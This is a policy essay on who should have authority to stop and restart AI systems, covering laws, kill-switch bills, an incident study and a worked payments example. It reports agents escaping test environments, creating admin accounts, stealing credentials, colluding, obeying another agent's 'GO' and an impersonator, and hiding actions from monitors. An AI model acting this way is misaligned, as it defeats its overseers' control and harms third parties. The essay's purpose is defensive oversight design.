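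Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AI project, any member of the technical staff could start a pause, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. To resume training, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board, including a plan for emergencies once the model is in use. She lists resuming after a pause as one of the potentially irreversible decisions that may need a supermajority. She also warns against hasty patches, because training a model to stop visible bad behaviour can teach it to hide that behaviour instead.

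Her two rules can conflict. Suppose a nine-member board votes five to four in favour of resuming, and a supermajority is six. Training stays paused if resuming needs six votes, but resumes if extending the pause needs six. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say what happens when neither side has enough votes, or when the first hour runs out before anyone senior has answered. Staying paused is the safer default for a model that may be dangerous, as long as staff can quickly clear an obvious false alarm without going to the board, which she also seems to intend.

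Few rules for AI deal with this question. Perez examined forty laws, standards and other instruments and found none that fully explained when operation may resume.

The agent also has to accept permission only from someone authorised to give it. In OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused after recognising that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A paused agent should be unable to resume until someone with restart authority unlocks it from outside.

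### How the Boeing 737 MAX came back

The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case of a long stop and a restart. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed 132 days later. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying. A committee of the House of Representatives later revealed that the FAA had estimated there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the European Union followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one the next day after new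 evidence linked the two accidents. It had waited for evidence of danger, while other regulators acted because they doubted the aircraft was safe.

The FAA was much more demanding about the restart. In late 2019 it took back Boeing's authority to issue safety certificates for newly built 737 MAXs. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable for the aircraft's return was unrealistic. The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020 and invited public comments. Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself before lifting the 20-month grounding on 18 November 2020.

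He required Boeing to change the software so that it compared two sensors. Airlines had to reroute some wiring, retrain their pilots and test-fly each stored aircraft before it carried passengers again. Regulators in Canada and Europe made their own decisions two months later.

The process cost Boeing many billions of dollars, and a company under such pressure would have struggled to judge its own evidence fairly. But it is an imperfect model, because the review concentrated on the flight controls and the return to service didn't depend on whether Boeing could assemble aircraft properly. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out its bolts. This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day.

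An AI company that restarts its agents after fixing one flaw faces the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after repairing the hijacked service, but it had not corrected the agents' tendency to work together.

### The state in which a stopped system is left

Whoever orders or approves a stop also has to make sure it holds. At Lac-Mégantic, a parked oil train ran away after firefighters shut down its burning locomotive. Several people had believed the train was secure. Canada's Transportation Safety Board reported in 2014 that the engineer had applied seven hand brakes when the train needed at least 17. He had tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so he couldn't tell whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. After the fire, the railway sent a track foreman with no background in running locomotives. Nobody started another engine to maintain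 pressure in the air brakes, and everyone left. The train began to roll about an hour later.

The firefighters had good reason to shut the engine down, but nobody who understood the brakes checked the train afterward. AI systems can similarly depend on parts that are running. If staff hurriedly switch off a whole cluster of computers, they may also switch off the monitor or firewall that was containing an agent elsewhere.

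A stop can also leave dangerous access in place. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent created an administrator account on the afternoon of 19 July. Responders began stopping OpenAI's test runs at 17:37 that day, but they didn't delete the account until 00:55 the next day. Any agent still running during those more than seven hours could have used it.

Evidence is also easy to lose. OpenAI's rebuild of the hijacked service on 5 and 6 July erased the agents' message board. A copy of the old service might have shown the leaders of the response what they had missed before the tests resumed. After the attack, OpenAI handled the main model better by quarantining its weights, which prevented further use but kept the model available for study.

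### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work after agents had escaped from test environments.

| What stopped | Who announced it | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools, from July | OpenAI, 18 August | Each job had to be judged safe, some after changes | Some had resumed by 18 August; many had not |
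| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | OpenAI, 18 August | None stated, though OpenAI used the time to strengthen security and monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, 18 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Started again on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI, 25 September | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more security testing | Resumed on 1 October |
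| Anthropic: some reinforcement learning environments and non-essential training | Anthropic, August | None reported | Not reported |

OpenAI said the August pauses were expensive but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing, not counting the cost of the delays.

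It is hard to tell whether OpenAI met its own condition for the largest run. On 18 August it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. When it announced the restart, OpenAI said new safety and security requirements were in place. It also published encouraging results for Astra, which never tried to break into decoy targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 percent of cases. But the run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI never said how much evidence would be enough.

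The next escape came 23 days after that restart. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI had relied on a safety case for the training run and admitted that it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed, correctly, that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case can fail if one of its assumptions is false, so the people who approve a restart need to ask who has tried to prove each one wrong.

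OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause were more specific, and by its own account it met both. It placed two independent blocks on the route the agent had used. It then had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also improved its shutdown systems and did not resume training the model that had escaped.

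However, OpenAI had promised only to carry out more security testing, so it could have met that condition whatever the testers found. A better condition would have specified in advance which findings would keep the models off, such as any route to the internet that the monitor failed to detect.

No outsider appears to have approved the restart. OpenAI announced it on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks after training had resumed, so nobody outside could have objected beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations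 it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's pause is harder to assess. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic froze some of its training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Without a published condition for resuming, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic restarted because it had solved the problem or because it had waited long enough.

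## What the law says about who decides

No AI law seems to specify which employees at OpenAI or Anthropic should order or end these pauses. AI laws usually put duties on the company as a whole and let it choose who carries them out. A few rules require the company to designate someone, and several proposals would also let a government official order a stop.

### A stop button for the overseer

The EU AI Act (2024) has some of the most detailed rules on stopping AI systems. They apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider (the company that supplies the system) must build it so that the people overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

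These overseers act for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and "suspend the use of that system".

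The overseer therefore has the means to stop the system but no explicit duty to do so. That duty falls on the deployer, which may choose who acts on its behalf.

Suppose a recruiter oversees hiring software and notices that it has rejected every applicant over fifty. The law requires the provider to give her a way to interrupt it, but her employer might have told her to ask a manager first. A court could decide that she then lacks the necessary authority, though the law does not settle this. If she stops the software and her manager restarts it, the employer may have broken Article 26(5), which carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

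Lawmakers could have been more specific, as they were in Article 14(5). Before a deployer acts on a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, so either can block the action.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system is on the market or in use, so an internal test like ExploitGym would probably have fallen outside these articles even in Europe.

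### Rules that require a company to name someone

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers the most capable models, including those behind agents like OpenAI's. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter makes companies define who is responsible for the gravest risks at every level, from the board to operational teams. A company can satisfy this by dividing the work as follows:

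- A board committee oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents.
- Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors that work.
- An internal or external auditor checks that the arrangements are adequate.

The code is far more specific than the AI Act, but it puts executives in charge of emergencies involving their own products. The executive without that conflict of interest supports and monitors them but has no power under the code to overrule them. The code also does not specify whether an engineer may stop a model before the executives respond.

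The code also commits companies to withhold, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable but, as Perez points out, each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The European Commission can separately require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

The closest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It adds that responsibilities for doing so should be "assigned and understood".

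That phrase is clearer about who decides than most of the binding rules, because an organisation that follows it must choose someone and make sure that person knows. The trigger is broad enough to include an agent that leaves its test environment. But the organisation can choose anyone, including an executive who might be asleep when the alarm goes off. The framework is also voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

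### Seven binding rules in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and other instruments that govern AI. He counted a stopping requirement as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or made developers build in the ability to halt. Only seven instruments contained a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

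The ratio somewhat understates how much the law covers, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, which are generally not binding.

But several of the seven have little to do with dangerous systems. California's law concerns labels. If a company learns that a licensee has modified its AI so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. China's 2023 measures mainly target illegal content.

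Only EU law, Vietnam's law and one of Korea's laws provide for stopping a system in operation. Perez thinks Vietnam's law allocates responsibility the most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold the power and no dedicated institution supports it.

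| Instrument | What it provides | Who inside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Overseers must be able to interrupt the system | Whoever the deployer appoints |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend use of a risky system | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | The company withdraws a model with unacceptable risks | Executives manage serious incidents; nobody named for an immediate stop |
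| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | The organisation should be able to deactivate the system | Someone the organisation must choose and inform |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers act after a serious incident | Not specified |
| Korea's informatisation law | Companies obey an agency's shutdown request unless they have good cause not to | Not specified |

California's refinery rule, which names the qualified operator in charge of a unit, shows that a law can be more exact. But refineries have had such operators for decades, while AI companies organise their work in different ways and often reorganise it. A law that named one job title for all of them would soon go out of date. The law could still require each company to name a person and a deputy and to prove that both can act.

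### What stopped 241 harmful systems

Perez's study of AI harm gives some idea of who stops systems in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

Perez used the models to classify each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been feasible. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. He wrote the questions before the models classified any of the 1,400 incidents. He finalized his rules for resolving disagreements after a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying them to the full set.

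In the roughly 80 percent of incidents where nothing stopped the system, people may still have reacted. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision | 76 |
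| An order from an agency or executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Agencies, courts and infrastructure providers account for 133 of the 241 stops, or 55 percent. Companies may stop their own systems more often than these figures suggest, because an incident probably never reaches the database if an engineer halts an agent before it hurts anyone, whereas courts and agencies mostly act in public. The recorded stops by companies include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The categories don't separate decisions by executives from decisions by engineers, so the study cannot show which group stops systems more often.

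When there was no way to stop a system, whether people lacked the authority or the technology depended heavily on the type of harm. Authority was missing in 92 percent of these cases when the harm was economic, but in only 20 percent when it was physical. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so these cases are weak evidence about systems like OpenAI's.

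Perez also found that 32 percent of the agentic systems were stopped, compared with 18 percent of the non-agentic ones. This may be because people watch agentic systems more closely, or because those systems do more obvious damage. The models also classified how autonomous a system was less reliably than what had stopped it.

The two models agreed 80 percent of the time on what had stopped a system, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because in most incidents nothing stopped the system. Perez's chance-corrected score implies that coders guessing with the same overall frequencies would have agreed about 63 percent of the time. On feasibility, the models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent expected by chance.

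Both models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they agreed and changed his classification of five. He deliberately picked hard cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower. The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least certain result, since he has no measure of how often the models agreed on it. The finding that most systems kept running is much more certain. If he had resolved the disputed cases the other way, the share without a stop would have risen to about 86 percent.

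### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The directive is a rare case of a government imposing an immediate halt on a leading AI company. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

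Perez writes that the government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It called the directive an export-control measure but did not publish the text or its precise legal basis.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The government had decided that some people must lose access, but the company couldn't tell who they were, so everyone lost access to both models. Sorting users by nationality would have avoided most of the disruption, but checking millions of people's citizenship would have created other problems. The ban on foreign employees may also have excluded some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

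Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If it was right about the other models, the shutdown achieved little, because an attacker could have switched to one of them. The government may have had secret evidence to the contrary, which outsiders cannot judge. Anthropic did accept that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

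The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, once Anthropic had a filter that blocked the bypass. Making the return depend on a fix was sensible, but because the directive was secret, outsiders could not check whether the government had set that condition at the start or agreed to it later.

That same month, OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The delay was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order on AI, signed a week before the June directive, did not give any official the power to halt a model already in use.

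### Proposals for an official kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would create such a power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

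The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. He or she would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
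- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The last item is very broad, since an agent that misreads its instructions could count as pursuing an unintended goal. But the order must be proportionate, so a minor case should not lead to a full shutdown.

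The bill may be too narrow in another way, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such definition, and that the model was not yet available to anyone else. Lawmakers could solve this by exempting a test only while the system stays inside its test environment.

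California is considering a similar power. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require a kill switch (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made developers maintain a full shutdown capability and describe in advance when they would use it.

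Under the proposals in the agencies' report, developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays reporting from the Anadolu news agency, describes the evidence officials would need and the limits on their orders.

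| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| On what finding | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| How strong a measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that removes the threat |
| How a company can object | Petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days; a petition does not suspend the order | Court review, with the order in force unless a judge suspends it |
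| When the order ends | Not specified | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Status in early December 2026 | In a House committee | Not yet law |

Neither plan appears to name anyone inside the company. The federal bill requires the company to obey an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm compliance. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The fine would deter a company near the revenue threshold, but a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would take in more than the maximum fine each day. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

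Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce the bill. Its chances may improve in the next Congress, because the Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing some new duties on developers.

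In late November, California Governor Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The legislature was due back on 7 December. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute in July, according to Perez.

### Whether an outsider should be able to order a stop

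The best argument for letting a government official order a shutdown is that the official, unlike an executive, doesn't lose revenue from it and can act for people who never agreed to the risk, such as Hugging Face's customers. Supporters of the federal bill also argue, in a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that no law guarantees that the companies can shut down their systems. This is a good reason to require the capability even if the government never orders a shutdown.

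The bill would also require Homeland Security to verify a shutdown by audit, inspection or similar means. Such a check might have found the copy of OpenAI's model that the company missed until 29 July.

But an official would usually act too late to take the place of people inside the company. OpenAI didn't connect the July attack with its own agents until days after Hugging Face had locked them out, so Homeland Security would have had no company to send an order to. The bill would then give a company 15 days to report an incident. California's proposal would cut the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but that is still far too slow for an agent that is stealing passwords.

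Officials can also shut down more than they need to. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. The American moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 illustrates the risk. A court blocked it because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded, but the government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of that damage may have come from the disaster itself, but needlessly shutting down a widely used model could also cause harm that lasts after the model is back in use.

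More precise orders would reduce this risk. When the US road safety regulator acted on Tesla's Autosteer in 2023, the company sent a software update to about two million cars, which all stayed on the road. An AI regulator could similarly order a company to switch off one dangerous ability, if the company had built a way to do so.

Officials might also use the power dishonestly, or not use it at all. A government could threaten a company it disliked with a shutdown, and secrecy like that around the June directive would make this hard to detect. A government that wanted faster development might ignore a real danger. In September, President Trump dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI will destroy the world, so his appointees might well hesitate to stop a leading American model. Published reasons and quick court review would help protect against needless shutdown orders, but would do much less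 when an official fails to order a necessary one.

California's proposal seems to give the government a better role than the federal bill does, because the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger. The company's staff would still have to act first, and they would have to carry out any order the state gave. If nobody had decided beforehand who may withdraw a model, they could spend much of a 90-minute deadline finding out.

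## Writing down who may stop the system, and testing that it works

Deciding this beforehand takes a short document and some practice. A company can work through it in this order:

1. List every point at which someone can stop the system.
2. Give each kind of stop a holder, a deputy and a time limit.
3. Write down the triggers.
4. Give the holders credentials that work.
5. Write down who must hear about a stop and who may restart the system.
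6. Protect anyone who stops it in good faith.
7. Rehearse.

Calder, an invented company, pays invoices for several hundred small businesses. Its AI agents start work at ten each night, matching each invoice to an order, looking up the supplier's bank details and sending the payment. They send four payments a minute, worth £600 each on average. A normal night has 1,500 payments, so the agents finish at about 4:15, before the bank's deadline of six. They are also allowed to change a supplier's bank details if the supplier writes to say it has moved banks.

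Calder is already taking more risk than governments advise. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, in a post that New Business reprints. Gulf News adds that an agent allowed to review invoices doesn't also need permission to change a supplier's bank details. Removing that permission would protect Calder better than any stop, but suppose Calder has decided to keep it.

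### Finding every point at which to stop it

The NCSC published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents had done things nobody approved. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and warns that ending the agent's own process may not be enough. An emergency control should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

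An agent that loses access to its model can't choose a next step, but a script it has already started may keep sending payments. Cutting the network stops the script from reaching the bank, though the script may try again once the network is back. Calder therefore needs to be able to cut off both the model and the network, as well as pause the agents.

It also needs to cancel the agents' credentials. The NCSC counts digital keys, permissions granted through other services and sessions that are still logged in as credentials, so changing a password may not be enough. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. If Calder's agents used an employee's account instead, cancelling their access would lock the employee out too, possibly while she was trying to help.

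The last two points are outside the agents. Calder's payment server passes each payment to the bank within seconds, and staff can tell it to hold the queue. The bank can also block the account. Without these controls, the agents' screen might show that everything had stopped while other systems were still carrying out instructions the agents had already sent.

Some of these controls may belong to other companies. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, point out that banks get most of their AI from suppliers, and that a named person at the bank has no real authority to stop it unless the contract grants that authority. Calder should find out now whether its bank will accept a request at one in the morning to block payments, and who may make it.

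The list is also useless for an agent that nobody knows about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools paid for the survey, so the figure is rough. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a register that gives each agent an owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. The expiry date is the most useful part, because it eventually stops an agent whose owner has left the company.

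### Holders, deputies and triggers

The power to stop a system should belong to whoever can reach the control before the harm becomes serious and knows enough to use it safely. For a short pause at night, that is the engineer on call. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security software company, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". Decisions about stops that last longer or are harder to undo can go to more senior people, because there is time to find them.

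Calder's triggers come from a list of things the agents must never do, which the NCSC advises organisations to write before they deploy an agent. They are:

- changing more than ten suppliers' bank details in an hour
- paying the same invoice twice
- contacting an address that isn't on the approved list
- paying out more than £200,000 in an hour, when the usual figure is £144,000

The engineer can check each of these without working out what the agents are trying to do. Separate monitoring software must watch for them, because the agents may not retain their instructions. The NCSC warns that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when its software compresses the record of what it has been told.

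Any such list will be incomplete, so the engineer may also pause the agents on suspicion alone. This is the finished table:

| Stop | Holder | Deputy | Trigger | Time limit | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agents and hold the payment queue | Engineer on call | Second engineer on call | Any trigger on the list, or suspicion | Within 10 minutes of the page; review within the next hour | Finance duty manager and second engineer, together |
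| Cut the agents' credentials, network and link to the model | Engineer on call | Second engineer on call | An agent acts after a pause, or contacts an unapproved address | At once | Head of security and finance duty manager, together |
| Ask the bank to block payments | Finance duty manager | Head of finance | Wrong payments may have left the queue | Within 15 minutes of learning this | Head of finance |
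| Take the agents out of service | Chief operating officer | Chief financial officer | Nobody has explained the fault after 24 hours | Decision due at 24 hours | Chief operating officer, after an outside check |
| Delete the agents' files | Chief operating officer and head of security, together | None | The investigation has ended | None | Nobody can |

A rota lists the name and phone number of the person in each role every night. If the engineer hasn't answered after five minutes, the software pages her deputy. If neither has responded after ten, the software pauses the agents automatically. The agents also stay paused if nobody finishes the review on time.

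There is no deputy for deletion decisions because deletion can always wait. The review is allowed an hour because the agents normally finish an hour and three quarters before the bank's deadline, and a pause of up to that length makes no payment late.

Calder also needs a fallback for longer stops, such as two clerks who pay the most urgent invoices by hand. Duffus and May argue that if managers won't switch off a failing system because the business would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper".

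### An alarm at one in the morning

At 1:00 the monitor reports that the agents have changed the bank details of eleven suppliers since midnight. Suppose a fraudster has sent forged letters, and a quarter of all payments now go to accounts he controls. The engineer and the software are the same under both schemes below, but in one she needs an executive's approval to stop the agents.

| Time | An executive must approve | The engineer may pause first |
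|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The monitor pages the engineer | The monitor pages the engineer |
| 1:04 | She answers and opens the log | She answers and opens the log |
| 1:06 | She is collecting evidence to show the executive | She sees that the trigger has been met, pauses the agents and holds the queue |
| 1:12 | She rings the chief operating officer, who is asleep | The finance duty manager starts checking the new accounts |
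| 1:25 | She reaches the chief financial officer, who asks what a stop would cost | He is still checking |
| 1:43 | He approves the stop | He is still checking |
| 1:45 | She pauses the agents and holds the queue | He is still checking |
| 1:50 | The finance duty manager starts checking the new accounts | He finds that the letters are forged, and the agents stay off |
| Payments sent after the alarm | 180 | 24 |
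| Payments to the fraudster | 45, worth £27,000 | 6, worth £3,600 |

Waiting for approval costs £23,400. Some of this loss occurs because an executive sleeps through a call, but the engineer also spends six minutes preparing a case that she wouldn't need if the decision were hers. If the chief operating officer had answered at 1:12 and agreed in time for a pause at 1:15, the fraudster would still have received 15 payments, worth £9,000.

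Now suppose the alarm is false. The eleven suppliers belong to one group that really has moved banks, and Calder's purchasing department confirmed this by phone the day before but didn't tell anyone on the night shift. If the engineer pauses first, the finance duty manager finds the note at 1:50 and they restart the agents. The 756 remaining payments finish at 4:59, still before the deadline. The needless stop costs about £150 in staff time.

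By the rule for weighing the two mistakes, pausing first is better if the chance that such an alarm is real is more than 150/(23,400 + 150), or about 0.6 percent. This calculation favours the executives, because it assumes they would recognise every false alarm and that waking them has no downside.

In the worst case, nobody reviews a false alarm until morning, and all 756 payments miss the deadline. If one in twenty carried a £40 late fee, the fees would come to about £1,500, and the threshold would rise to about 6 percent. Calder can avoid most of this by having someone in finance on duty. For stops that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the agents' files, requiring approval first could easily be the better choice.

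Making the payment server hold every payment for ten minutes before passing it to the bank would be a small technical change and would help even more. An engineer who held the queue at 1:06 would then catch everything the agents had sent since 12:56, including every payment sent after the alarm. If the engineer had to wait for approval until 1:43, 140 payments would still reach the bank. If the engineer only paused the agents, the server would keep releasing the last ten minutes' payments, so one button should both pause the agents and hold the queue.

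### Proving that a stop order is genuine

Anyone who can impersonate the engineer can stop Calder's payments. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues tested agents on the chat service Discord, and one agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris. A researcher other than Chris asked Ash for other people's private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel. Changing the name doesn't change an account's user ID, and Ash noticed that the ID wasn't its owner's and refused again.

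The researcher then opened a new private channel, again using the name "Chris". Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, so it accepted the name as proof of identity and obeyed. Putting the owner's user ID in Ash's permanent instructions would partly fix this, but only on Discord. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents need stronger proof, such as a cryptographic key or a second form of identification.

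Two of their other tests show why a stop order shouldn't be a message to the agent. In one, a researcher made Ash feel responsible for a privacy violation and demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept replying whenever someone new wrote to it because it had no way to block messages. In the other, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to do so.

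At Calder, stop orders go to control software on a machine that the agents can't reach. The engineer logs in with a password and a physical key at the start of her shift and stays logged in, so that a pause takes one press. The software checks that she is on the list of people allowed to give stop orders, which no agent can edit. Her credentials also have to be stored where the agents can't read them, unlike the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents took from the company's credential store.

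The more harm a forged order could do, the stronger the proof it should require. An impostor who pauses the agents costs Calder about £150, but one who restarts them during a fraud could cost it thousands. Restarting and deleting therefore need two people, each with their own key.

Logins also fail, sometimes because of the incident that calls for a stop. The engineer can then phone the company that hosts Calder's servers. Its staff pause the agents, then call her back on the number in a printed list to check that she made the request. The return call would expose a caller who was imitating her voice, and the agents wouldn't keep running during the check.

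### Telling people, restarting and protecting the engineer

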